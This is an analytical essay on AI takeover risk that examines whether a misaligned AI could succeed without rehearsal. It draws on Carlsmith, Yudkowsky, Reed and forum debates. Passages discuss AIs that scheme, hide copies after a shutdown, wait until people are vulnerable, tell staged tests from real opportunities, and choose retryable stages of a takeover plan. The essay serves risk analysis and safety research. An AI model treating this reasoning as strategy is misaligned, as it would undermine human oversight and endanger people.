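# The missing rehearsal problem for AI attempting takeover

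## What is the argument that an AI could not practise a takeover?

Some researchers worry that a future AI could take control of the world from people. The missing rehearsal argument, made by a number of sceptics, is that an AI would probably fail at takeover because it could neither practise it nor learn from examples of it. Nobody has ever seen an AI seize power, so there are no successes to copy, and an AI that tried and failed might not get another try. The argument has no canonical paper or settled name. People have made parts of it in essays and forum threads, often while arguing about something slightly different.

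A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's will. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) described how misaligned AI could lead to takeover in six steps: (1) very capable planning systems become possible; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; (4) some of the unsafe systems seek power in damaging ways; (5) this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance that all six would happen by 2070, and raised this to more than 10% a year later.

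The missing rehearsal argument is mainly an objection to the fifth step, scaling up, but it also bears on the first. The systems Carlsmith describes have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that they represent reasonably accurately what gaining and keeping power over people would lead to. A sceptic can grant everything else and still ask how a system could acquire that accuracy without practising a takeover.

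### How AI systems become good at things

Language models get most of their abilities in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data, piece by piece, and training can use each prediction to adjust the model's internal numbers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes repeated attempts at a task, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens the successful behaviour.

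The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes the second stage as a way of manufacturing data. Developers spend computing power on a great many attempts, use an automatic check to find the good ones, and train the model to produce more like those. One common method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. There is a catch: the model must already have some chance of hitting on a correct solution, because otherwise there is nothing to strengthen. According to Patel, this is why AI companies buy so many worked examples from human experts, with at least hundreds of experts behind each skill. (Marks for partial progress can help, but then somebody has to know what partial progress looks like.)

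Chess is a clear example of learning by practice. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that started from the rules and improved by playing against itself. It then beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero could examine far fewer positions because practice had taught it which lines were worth looking at.

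AlphaZero could play itself millions of times because chess is unusually easy to practise. A game takes little computing time. The rules specify exactly what each move does, so the program can test moves without acting in the outside world. Checkmate is easy to recognise, even for a beginner who doesn't know how to achieve it. A loss has no lasting consequences, because the next game starts from the same position.

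An AI could not practise a campaign for real power the way it practises chess. A campaign might take months or years, and no rules specify what happens after the AI bribes an official or breaks into a network. Progress can be hard to judge, because an ally who seems won over may be stalling. Opponents remember earlier attempts and improve their defences. Timothy B. Lee's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023) relies on much the same contrast between chess and a world that can only be understood through trial and error.

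### A reader's question

A reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) put the argument clearly and briefly in a question on the forum LessWrong. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The reader noted that language models have an enormous corpus of human writing and that chess programs can generate their own games. The reader then asked what the equivalent is for strategies that achieve real-world goals, where the options include all possible actions, events and counter-actions rather than only those in a well-defined domain.

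No massive corpus of strategies for wiping out humanity exists, and the reader argued that no one could generate one through simulation. That would take either real experiments, which are too slow and costly in the numbers needed, or a comprehensive world model, meaning an internal picture of how things work that predicts the results of actions. But whether AI can acquire such a model is the point in dispute, so appealing to simulation would be circular. The reader concluded that AI built under the current paradigm would probably never be able to devise effective strategies for wiping out humanity.

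The reader also estimated the size of the shortage. If a language model learns from roughly a quadrillion tokens (the word fragments in which it reads text), then a similar system for producing plans should need about a quadrillion historical cases, which is more than anyone has ever documented. Running a company on a business plan for three months would supply one case. The estimate is shaky, partly because the reader started from a corpus of about a petabyte, which is a quadrillion bytes, and a token usually takes up several bytes. A single case also contains many decisions and consequences, and a model that had read widely would not start from nothing. But even a figure a million times smaller would mean a billion three-month trials.

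The first person to reply began by hoping that anyone with a concrete answer would have the sense not to post it. This hampers the whole debate, because the most convincing rebuttal would be a workable plan, and people who fear takeover have good reason not to publish one.

The same respondent then addressed the reader's claims, saying that an AI has access in principle to everything people have recorded, including plans that worked, plans that failed and long discussions of why. The respondent added that real-world experiments are already under way, since people have given substantial sums in cryptocurrency to at least one AI that can pay humans to do things. The respondent also asked the reader to imagine, as a lower bound on what planning could achieve, an army of people with IQs of 180, working for subjective millennia with all recorded information and revising their plans as events unfold.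 The reader agreed that such an army could do impressive things but objected that the example assumed the superintelligence whose feasibility was in question. The respondent replied that it assumed only thinking near the top of the human range, plus a digital mind's speed, memory and ability to run in parallel.

Another respondent thought that language models are limited by the actions available to them, rather than by the strategies they can think of. The reader had said that a chess AI will never think of hiring a gig worker to drug its opponent, because no such strategy exists in its training domain. The respondent pointed out that the strategy does exist in a language model's training domain, if only because the reader had just posted it online, where it could end up in the next model's training data. People also keep expanding the actions available to these models by giving them access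 to the web and running the code they write.

This last reply is right about chess programs and language models, but it only partly answers the reader, who had asked about strategies that are effective when carried out. A model that can write down a thousand schemes still has to identify the few that would work. When the reader asked for examples of AI succeeding at real-world goals, the best one in the thread was a personal diet and training regimen.

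However, the choice between real experiments and a comprehensive world model leaves out the most likely option, which is a partial world model. People often plan with partial models they learned for other purposes. The open question is how good a partial model would have to be for an AI to plan a takeover.

### The premises

Put together from its various sources, the argument runs as follows:

1. Takeover requires competence at open-ended plans, carried out against opponents who respond.
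2. AI systems become competent at a kind of task through many examples of it or many scored attempts at it.
3. No body of successful AI takeovers exists, and neither developers nor an AI could safely generate one.
4. People will expose a failed attempt and punish it, so failures do not accumulate into practice.
5. Therefore an AI that attempted takeover would probably fail.

The LessWrong reader asserted the first three and did not discuss the fourth.

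Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) gives the fullest recent defence of the second and third premises. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and not much else. He cites the unevenness of their abilities and the behaviour of AI companies. Mechanize, a firm that builds training environments for reinforcement learning, describes an engineer spending a week on one environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. It would be odd to pay for this if skills transferred easily between tasks. Reed admits that he may be underestimating how well reinforcement learning generalises, but says that AI companies have had more than a year to demonstrate broad generalisation and have not.

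An earlier version of the argument lets us check the second premise against events. *A Data limited future* (Hobson, 2022) predicted that deep learning would master anything with enough data and stall elsewhere. In particular, it would not learn to make breakthroughs in AI research, because there are too few examples of humans making them. A model trained on code would reproduce existing algorithms with minor adjustments that any competent programmer could make. Hobson thought this limit could plausibly last more than a decade. Less than four years later, Reed opened his essay by remarking that AI systems were starting to build themselves.

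Reed's explanation is that programming is a special case, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself, whereas most occupations leave only descriptions, commentary and advice. That may well be right, and a computer can also run code to see whether it works. But it means that a shortage of examples of a field's most advanced work is a poor guide to what AI can do there when examples of simpler work are plentiful and results are easy to check. The second premise should therefore cover feedback as well as examples.

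The third premise depends heavily on ruling out simulation. A commenter on Hobson's post objected that physics, software and fusion reactors can all be simulated on a computer, so an AI could practise on them without limit. Hobson replied that a human engineer uses a simulation to learn about reality and stays within the region where it is accurate. An AI in training has the opposite incentive, since it earns its score by any means available, including designs that exploit the simulator's errors. A useful simulator would have to be broad, accurate and fast enough to run millions of blind trials. This argument is strong for reactors and stronger for politics, which has no agreed equations to simulate.

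Reed adds two more difficulties. The first is that an AI confined to a data centre cannot easily tell real improvement from a better score on its own tests. Even in coding, which is supposed to be the easy case, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark. The second, which Reed offers more tentatively and borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some of the relevant information is what millions of people would choose, and this does not exist until they are given the choice. This argument is easy to overstate, because an AI planning a takeover would rarely need to know what millions of people prefer. Knowing how a few dozen officials and engineers are likely to react might be enough.

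For the fourth premise the main source is the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023), in *The bullseye framework*. On this account any plan for world domination will contain steps that no amount of computing can settle in advance, so the AI has to experiment. Experiments take time, go wrong through bad luck, and can give the plan away. Each discovery then makes the next attempt harder, because people tighten monitoring and security. (How far a failed attempt really rules out a second one is a separate matter.)

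An AI that hides its aims would find it especially hard to practise a takeover, because rehearsing openly would reveal its motive. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the chance at about 25% that ordinary training methods, applied to a goal-directed AI that understands its own situation, would produce one that performs well in training partly as a strategy for gaining power later. Among his reasons for comfort, Carlsmith lists the possibility that the pretence would not be worthwhile for such an AI, because the chance of its goals ending up with enough power may be too low. A lack of practice would lower that chance further.

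### Three different things are missing

Sceptics usually say that the AI lacks "data", and this covers three separate shortages.

One thing an AI would lack is examples of others' successful takeovers, recorded in enough detail to imitate. This shortage alone would not necessarily prevent a takeover, since AlphaZero succeeded without any human games to study.

Another is practice runs, the AI's own attempts with their outcomes. Reed illustrates the difference with Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice written by players. Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes compellingly about Dominion but, in his experience, is not great at playing it. Training rewarded it for advice that looks good and never for winning. He gives no match results, so this is more an impression than a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible because learning from a description of a task is different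 from learning from a record of someone doing it.

The last is feedback on how good the AI is, which matters for calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. An AI might have a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it would succeed at takeover if it tried, and not know it. It might also be sure of an advantage it did not have. Reed's other board game, Twilight Imperium, illustrates the problem. A game takes about twelve hours, and he plays so rarely that he has weeks to perfect a strategy beforehand. Yet within about five minutes of play, his model of the game has almost no predictive value. He had rules to read and time to think, but nothing in his preparation had shown him that the plan was bad.

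The first two shortages limit what an AI can do, while the third affects when it tries and could lead an overconfident system to act too early. The third is also the easiest to partly make up for without anyone noticing, because an AI can forecast elections, price movements or the outcome of other people's schemes and check its forecasts against the news. That would test its understanding of the world, but not its ability to carry out its own plans.

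### How strong a conclusion?

People who use the argument draw conclusions of very different strength from it.

The boldest conclusion is that an AI could never take over. The LessWrong reader came close to this for AI built with current methods. So did titotal, who does not believe that an AI will ever both want to take over and be able to, although the essay's summary limits the claim about ability to AI "at least early on". This conclusion requires the second premise to hold almost without exception. Nothing else could substitute for practice, however capable the AI became, and the shortage of practice would have to last.

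A middle position is that first attempts will probably fail. This follows if the four premises are sound, and it is roughly what Reed forecasts. He expects that a typical misaligned AI that broke out after a year of improving itself inside a data centre would feel as he does by the second round of the board game Twilight Imperium, when his fleets have been destroyed and his intended allies are overrunning his home system.

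This forecast assumes that some AI will attempt a takeover while still unprepared, but one that understood its own inexperience might wait. It also assumes an AI developed in isolation. Reed thinks that superintelligence is possible and that the missing practice will come from deploying AI throughout the economy, which AI companies are already trying to do. A system with years of experience in negotiating, managing staff and running networks would not be the novice in his analogy, even if it had never attempted a takeover. A commenter on titotal's essay made a similar point, listing strategic planning, cybersecurity and running large organisations among the subskills that developers will train for commercial reasons.

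The most modest conclusion is that takeover needs more capability than people often assume. Several points in Grace (2022), *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, support this conclusion, though she does not make the missing rehearsal argument herself. She notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, an exceptionally clever scientist, working on it. This suggests that an AI somewhat smarter than a person would not match what a whole society can do. She also describes a possible world in which schemes can become only slightly more complicated than today's before uncertainty overwhelms them.

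The modest version of the argument is by far the easiest to defend, because it requires only that inexperience puts the AI at some disadvantage. It doesn't establish how large that disadvantage is, and a more capable system built two years later might be able to overcome it.

### How much depends on slow learning

The second premise is based on the low sample efficiency of deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Deep learning systems need a great many examples or attempts to become competent.

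Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, but that is the top of the range his figures give, and the bottom is about 50,000. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) puts the upper bound at 30 to 40 million words heard by age three. Its main finding is that children's word learning speeds up over time, while that of language models does not, even when researchers train the models on speech addressed to children. The researchers suggest that children's increasingly efficient use of what they hear may explain why they need so much less of it than the models do.

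Patel answers two common objections to this kind of comparison. The first is that evolution may have done our pretraining for us. Patel replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the leading models take up terabytes, so evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning than the learned content. The second is that we should perhaps count everything children see and touch, which would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of that input and are just as intelligent.

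Or perhaps bigger models will close the gap. Here there is some mathematics. In the scaling law that researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022, a model's prediction error is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. The two shrinking terms simply add, so a larger N can remove only the first of them. When developers split a computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term equals β/α times the data term. Letting N grow without limit then frees the data term to rise by a factor of 1 + β/α with no change in the error, which means that D can fall by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the fitted values, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28, this comes to between eight and nine. Patel rounds it to ten. Against a gap of at least 50,000, even an infinitely large model of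 the present kind would hardly help.

With learning this slow, the "many" in the second premise means thousands or millions, and a few dozen well-documented coups are far too few. But the LessWrong reader recognised that this could change, and offered to reconsider if AI came to need ever less data with no sign of levelling off. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that something like this is likely. Forethought accepts that today's systems learn inefficiently, and expects this to still be true when AI first matches humans at AI research. After that, it expects automated researchers to invent an algorithm that can learn from as few examples as a person needs, and from data just as messy.

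Forethought thinks a learning algorithm invented in a data centre would also work outside it, because learning algorithms transfer to new tasks better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the algorithm used to train it can also train a network to play Go. Similarly, people can learn string theory even though human learning evolved on the savannah.

Reed first replies that automated researchers could not tell which of two learning algorithms was better without trying them on a varied set of real problems. This seems overstated, since AI research is itself a real problem and they would have full access to it. His second reply, that learning more efficiently will not help if there is no relevant data to learn from, is harder to dismiss.

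Whether an AI has zero relevant experience depends on what counts as relevant. There are no records of AI takeovers, and there would still be none for a system that learned as quickly as a person. Such a system also couldn't rehearse the whole plan or find out beforehand how good it was. But it could learn a great deal from a few analogous cases and, if its developers had given it continual learning (lasting improvement from experience gained after training has ended), correct itself during the attempt. Most human plotters are in about the same position, having never carried out a coup before, and some of them succeed. For an AI like that, the second premise would no longer give any special reason to expect failure, though the AI would still face the ordinary difficulty of doing something large for the first time against people who want to stop it.

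## Would a takeover really allow only one attempt?

The fourth premise of the missing rehearsal argument is that people will expose and punish a failed takeover attempt, so an AI can't build up practice through repeated failures. If so, takeover is one-shot, meaning that failing once rules out trying again. Writers on AI risk have discussed one-shot projects at length, but nearly always out of worry that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, which means making sure an AI far more capable than people has goals that are safe for them. Most of what they say also applies to an AI's one try at takeover.

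### Humanity's one try

*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines Yudkowsky's claim that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because nobody learns from an error that kills everyone. Carlsmith points out that the lack of a second try matters only if failure is reasonably likely. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try at not being poisoned, but it worries nobody because poison is so unlikely.

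Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, generally by working in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to teach them what they need. He thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that no such settings will exist, which is different from the claim that nobody can repeat the final step. The missing rehearsal argument also needs both claims, because an AI that could prepare well enough on lesser schemes would not need a second try at a takeover.

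For Carlsmith, the first critical try comes when AI first has a decisive strategic advantage. He distinguishes four types:

- **Unilateral:** one AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other.
- **Coordination:** a set of AI agents could take over by working together, and they are able to do so.
- **Short-term correlation:** people would lose control if a set of AI agents all sought power within a fairly short period, even without coordinating.
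- **Long-term correlation:** the same would happen if they did so over a fairly long period.

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent a unilateral advantage by keeping the rest of the world powerful enough relative to any single AI. A coordination advantage is harder to prevent, because the defences against one superintelligent AI may consist largely of other superintelligent AIs. Stopping AIs from communicating would help prevent coordination, but not short-term correlation, which needs no communication. When correlated cases are spread over a longer period, people have more time to notice and correct each one.

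The missing rehearsal argument is strongest against a unilateral takeover and barely applies to one that no AI planned. A lone AI would need a complete plan that works. A group would also have to find out who would join without giving the plan away, which is hard to practise safely. But in the correlation cases there may be no takeover plan. In Carlsmith's example, one AI escapes from its developer and copies itself across server farms in one country, while another does something similar elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first. Each AI only has to be good at escaping and spreading.

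### Recoverable parts and irretrievable wholes

Yudkowsky (2026) returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). He was answering people who think that testing weaker AIs beforehand gives humanity more than one try. His main examples come from spaceflight and war.

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and had spent years on careful planning, but no test on Earth would have faithfully reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky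 accepts that the mission would have failed much sooner without this preparation.

France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along much of its border, in 1929. Its planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to take at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through, which would give France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly enough to win, and France could not go back and fortify the gap. According to Yudkowsky, part of the problem was that the First World War had left French generals confident in beliefs that were wrong.

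Yudkowsky then imagines a French official objecting that war isn't one-shot, since France will fight many small engagements and can afford to lose some. He calls this a fallacy of composition, because errors in the parts may be survivable even when failure of the whole is not. An ordinary shoe start-up can redesign its shoes many times, but it gets only one chance to succeed as a company before its money or its employees' hope runs out.

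This is correct. Being able to send any number of fraudulent emails does not give an AI many attempts at takeover, so it does not answer the missing rehearsal argument. But a project that can fail only once as a whole may still have many parts that can fail repeatedly, so it is also a fallacy to infer that each part allows only one attempt.

The Maginot Line is a good example of preparation for a contest that allowed only one attempt. A commenter argued that France built it to force the German army into a single decisive battle, preferably in Belgium, and that it succeeded. The military historian Bret Devereaux, in *Collections* (2021), likewise describes France building fortresses before both world wars to close off certain lines of attack. On this account, the fortifications largely worked, and France lost because its field army lost a battle it could not refight. Yudkowsky mentions that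 the French had rehearsed in war games, which suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes, but ignored the results.

### How much carries over

Several people replied to Yudkowsky that they had never denied there would be a critical try. One of the first commenters said the real disagreement was over how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will carry over to dangerous ones. Stories about space probes cannot answer that question. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks agreed, and thinks that each level of AI capability brings some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, which work on weaker systems can change substantially.

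A defender of Yudkowsky answered that the question had always been whether people would learn enough, not whether they would learn anything. Saying that paintings bring in money doesn't answer whether this month's paintings will cover the rent. That is fair, but nobody in the discussion had a way to measure how much learning is enough.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs scenario exercises at the AI Futures Project, thinks being a "first" try is a matter of degree. Launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere is at one extreme, and sending new astronauts to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip is at the other. He also thinks preparation can help, because realistic tests can make a try less of a first, and layers of monitoring and redundancy can make failure less than catastrophic.

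A former aerospace engineer in the same discussion gave failure rates for cubesats, small satellites that university teams often build from off-the-shelf parts. Until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%. The engineer mostly credits companies that launched many copies of one design, and suppliers whose components had already flown on other people's satellites. A team launching its first satellite could therefore benefit from earlier attempts by others. An AI could benefit in the same way wherever its plan used methods that criminals, companies or armies had already tested.

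However, working up gradually helps only if the smaller steps reveal whatever could go wrong in the larger one. Another commenter gave the example of someone who fears that a nuclear weapon of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere. Testing one a tenth as large, then one twice as large as that, does nothing to make the full-sized test safer.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a way that early attempts at alignment might be informative about the last. Each generation of AI would align a successor only slightly more capable than itself, so one large leap would become many small ones, and the labour available for checking would grow along with the capability to be checked. A commenter objected that this assumes people can already build a trustworthy AI to start the process. An AI seeking power might also try to proceed by small steps, and it would likewise need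 to learn something about the last step from the early ones.

### The same argument from the AI's side

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether the curse also applies to a misaligned AI attempting takeover. If so, wouldn't the first attempt probably fail?

The difficulty of succeeding on a first try probably applies to the AI too. NASA lost the Mars Observer despite knowing the physics and having flown similar missions. An AI planning a takeover would have no previous takeovers to learn from, and people's behaviour is much harder to predict than that of gases. If careful preparation is usually not enough for human engineers to succeed on a first try, there is some reason to think it would not be enough for the AI. An AI might also be able to learn enough from lesser schemes, if people can learn enough from weaker AIs. Anyone who accepts either argument for one side but not the other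 has to identify a relevant difference between humans and the AI.

One commenter argued that having only one attempt wouldn't matter if the AI were far more intelligent than its opponents, just as it wouldn't matter to someone playing chess against a baby. The questioner replied that society, unlike chess, can't be worked out on a computer. In the questioner's view, the first AI to attempt a takeover would have no experimental data on how people react and almost certainly couldn't predict their reactions perfectly.

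I think these two were imagining different AIs.

If the gap between an AI and humans were as wide as the one between an adult and a baby, a single attempt would be enough. But Carlsmith notes that there may be no sharp point at which an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. There might be a succession of systems, each more likely than the last to succeed if it tried. An early system could decide that a takeover attempt was worth the risk well before it was certain of success.

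Another commenter observed that war is one-shot for both sides, and one of them often wins. Germany's advance through the Ardennes was a gamble too, and it worked. The attacker only has to make fewer serious mistakes than the defender. This weakens the inference from "one-shot" to "would probably fail", because we can't tell from the lack of a second try which side will make a serious mistake first.

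Kokotajlo's rough estimates support this. He would give humanity perhaps a two-thirds chance of success if the only problems were a single critical try and people's usual optimism about their own projects. He gets to an 80% or 90% chance of failure by adding repeated critical tries, poor understanding of how AI works, secrecy and, above all, the race between companies. So even someone this worried doesn't think a single unrepeatable try usually fails. With the same two-thirds chance, an AI would be more likely to succeed than fail, unless it had further handicaps.

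An AI might also choose not to attempt a takeover. Yudkowsky says that good engineers in unforgiving fields succeed partly by turning down projects that are beyond them. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that safely makes people immortal, for example, would refuse. An AI with equally good judgement would refuse a takeover it was likely to fail at, at least until its prospects improved.

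### Where the two sides differ

Waiting is easier for the AI than for its developers. Carlsmith notes that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening, and competition makes it hard for them to delay. Kokotajlo reports that in several of his group's exercises, the AIs warned that they could not reliably align the next generation, and the people playing chief executives overruled them. A misaligned AI could wait until a war or natural disaster made people more vulnerable. It couldn't wait indefinitely, though, because its developers might retrain or replace it, or an AI with different goals might act first.

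The two sides also differ in who can survive a failure. If misaligned AI kills everyone, humanity has no more tries. A failed takeover ends the AI's chances only if people notice it, trace it to the AI and remove every copy. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an engineered pathogen that fails to work as intended and that nobody detects, leaving the AI free to try something else. Another guessed that an AI might get between 10 and 1,000 tries, but gave no derivation. (What a large number of attempts would add up to is a separate question.)

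*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the AI openly went rogue and the players shut it down internationally, unplugging all the servers. They still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. An exercise like this shows what its participants found plausible, not what would happen. But it does raise a real difficulty for the fourth premise, since people could expose an AI and still fail to get rid of it.

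Hidden copies would not guarantee an AI a second attempt either. Yudkowsky opens his essay with Viking 1, a Mars lander that NASA could repair from Earth by sending it new software. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and NASA could never contact it again to correct the error. An AI would likewise lose its means of recovery if its failed attempt led investigators to its backups.

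Whether a surviving copy gives "the same" AI another try depends on the AI's goals. Carlsmith roughly counts copies and successors as one agent if they share a causal history and work towards the same outcomes in the world. If each copy instead cares about what happens to itself, the copies are separate agents, and one that fails and is deleted gets no second try. People could also lose even if the AI does too. One commenter pointed out that an AI might kill everyone with a virus and then be unable to keep itself running.

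If an AI can tell a real opportunity from a test, its developers can learn little from tests about what it would do with a real one. Kokotajlo asks us to imagine a space capsule whose software has a setting that is always 1 in tests and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. Tests of such a capsule would reveal little about how it flies with people inside. EleutherAI, a research group that has modelled takeover risk, describes a similar clash between the intuition that people can learn from experience and the intuition that scheming models will deny them that experience.

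This advantage disappears if the AI can't tell real opportunities from staged ones. Suppose developers have staged 99 of every 100 apparent opportunities, and the AI judges each kind correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 opportunities, it would correctly identify 9 of the 10 real ones but also mistake 99 of the 990 staged ones for real. An opportunity that looked real would be staged 11 times out of 12. The AI would have to be much more than 90% accurate before acting made sense, and getting feedback on its accuracy would be dangerous.

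### A plan with ten stages

An AI's chance of completing a takeover can depend heavily on which stages allow retries. Suppose a takeover has ten stages, all of which must succeed, and the AI has an independent 90% chance at each. If any failure ends the attempt, the AI's chance of completing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If every stage allows one retry at the same odds, the AI fails a stage only by failing twice, which happens 1% of the time, so its overall chance rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%. If every stage except the last allows a retry, the overall chance is 0.99^9 × 0.9, or about 82%.

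| Stages that forbid a retry | Chance of completing all ten |
| --- | --- |
| None | 90% |
| The last one | 82% |
| Any three | 68% |
| Any five | 56% |
| All ten | 35% |

If only the last stage can't be retried, the takeover is still one-shot in Yudkowsky's sense, because a failure there is final. But the AI's chances are far closer to what they would be if it could retry every stage than if it could retry none. So even when we know how good the AI is at each stage, a one-shot takeover could have very different odds of success depending on which stages the AI can retry.

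The 90% figures are illustrative, and retries may help less than this. Whatever caused the first failure may still be there, and people may be more alert. If each retry worked only half the time, the chance with retries at every stage would fall from 90% to 60%. If retries still worked 90% of the time but half of all first failures exposed the plot and ended it, the chance would be 57%. Monitoring can therefore make a large difference without catching every failure. But the stages would probably not be independent, since an AI good enough for one might well be good enough for the others. That would raise the 35% figure.

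A weak final stage matters more than any of this. If lack of practice cut the AI's chance of passing the last stage to 50%, its overall chance of success would be about 46% with one retry at each of the other nine stages. Even unlimited retries at those nine could not raise it above 50%.

The missing rehearsal argument therefore depends on which stages the AI could not retry, and on how well it could prepare for them. A failed attempt to steal money or break into a network would often look like ordinary crime, and the AI could try again. An open move against the people able to shut it down would be much harder to repeat. It would also be harder to practise, because a realistic rehearsal could itself look like a revolt. The fourth premise is plausible for such stages, and the argument needs only one, provided the AI cannot avoid it or prepare for it some other way.

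Human attackers often prepare for the part they can't repeat. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described how Germany trained glider-borne troops with a new portable explosive to take the Belgian fortress of Eben-Emael by surprise. They had to take it before its guns could stop the German advance across a key bridge. Germany could train these troops on its own territory. A closely monitored AI would have nowhere comparable to train unless it had already escaped or could do the equivalent training in its head.

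## Can general knowledge and planning replace experience?

An AI that could not rehearse a takeover in the world might still rehearse it internally, if it could predict the results of its actions. The usefulness of this rehearsal would depend on how accurate its predictions are and how many successive predictions the plan relies on.

A learner can become good at a task by repeating it until it learns the right response to each situation, but this helps little in a situation unlike any it has met. A learner with a world model can also plan. It imagines an action, predicts the situation that would follow, repeats the process from there, and chooses the sequence of actions that seems to end best. This lets it assess actions that nobody has tried.

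Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, helped build a simple planner for chess as a student in 2001. The program listed every possible sequence of four moves, scored the final positions by counting pieces (nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on), and worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move. It learned nothing from playing, but when the team presented it in class, it checkmated their professor while other students shouted suggestions to him.

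A reader of Lee's essay noticed that although planning had replaced the program's own experience, the program still relied on other people's. The rules of chess don't make a rook worth five points. People settled on that value after playing thousands of games, and the students copied it.

An AI planning a takeover could draw on human experience in the same way, though how much the record of past coups and conquests offers is a separate question. But it would have no rulebook, so it would have to rely on a model pieced together from text and unrelated work.

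### How errors build up

Suppose that each predicted step adds a small error ε, and that any error already present gets multiplied by L. After n steps the total error can reach

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

which is nε if L is 1, and ε(L^n − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. L depends on the situation more than on the planner. It is below 1 where the world corrects small deviations, as when an office follows the same procedure whoever applies. It is above 1 where small differences grow, as they do in the weather or a bank run. With an error of 1% per step, the totals are:

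| Steps ahead | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| 10 | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% | 187% |

A prediction with an error of 187% is worthless. The last column also shows why extra intelligence can help less than one might expect. When errors grow by a fifth at every step, a planner whose model is ten times as accurate can predict only about a dozen steps further before its errors become just as large.

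The usual way to handle prediction errors is to observe the result of each step and plan again from there. Chess programs search many moves ahead, but they play one move, wait for the reply and search again. An AI that could do this would need to get the next step right and avoid closing off its options, but it wouldn't need a correct twenty-step plan. Replanning works badly when a step can't be undone, or when the feedback is late or false.

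Prediction is even harder when opponents react. The students' program could always assume the best reply because the rules defined every possible reply, but people defending themselves against an AI could do something it had never considered. They would also have reason to push events towards situations the AI understood least, so its errors would tend to be largest where they did the most damage.

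### The case for trial and error

Lee thinks most important problems need this kind of contact with the world. Generals go into battle with incomplete and partly wrong information, and they learn from the fighting which of their assumptions were wrong. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light bulb filament. In *The Lean Startup* (2011), Eric Ries urged founders to build a bare version of their product quickly, because they can only find out whether customers want it by trying to sell it. Lee concludes that this trial and error is slow and usually takes a lot of help from other people, who won't want to help unless they understand what they are being asked to do and why.

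That last step is the weakest, because companies and criminal gangs both get useful work out of people who don't know what it is for. The Edison example is better, though it mostly shows how many trials a person needed with the knowledge of materials available in the 1870s. A better theory would have ruled out most of the candidates in advance. It probably would still have left more than one to test, and an AI may get only one attempt at some stages of a takeover.

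The LessWrong author juggins argued in January 2025 that competence requires failure, and that a system in an unfamiliar situation cannot judge its own skill. Taken literally, the first claim is too strong, since Lee's chess program learned nothing from its defeats and still beat the professor. The claim holds up better if other people's failures count, in which case competence requires that someone has failed at something similar and left a usable record of why.

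There is some evidence against the claim about judging one's own skill, which is a claim about calibration. *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), an essay about AI risk on José Luis Ricón's blog Nintil, mentions research at the AI company Anthropic in which models that put their confidence at 80% were right about 80% of the time. But that research was about answering questions, and a model that can judge which facts it knows may still be unable to judge whether it could win over a suspicious official.

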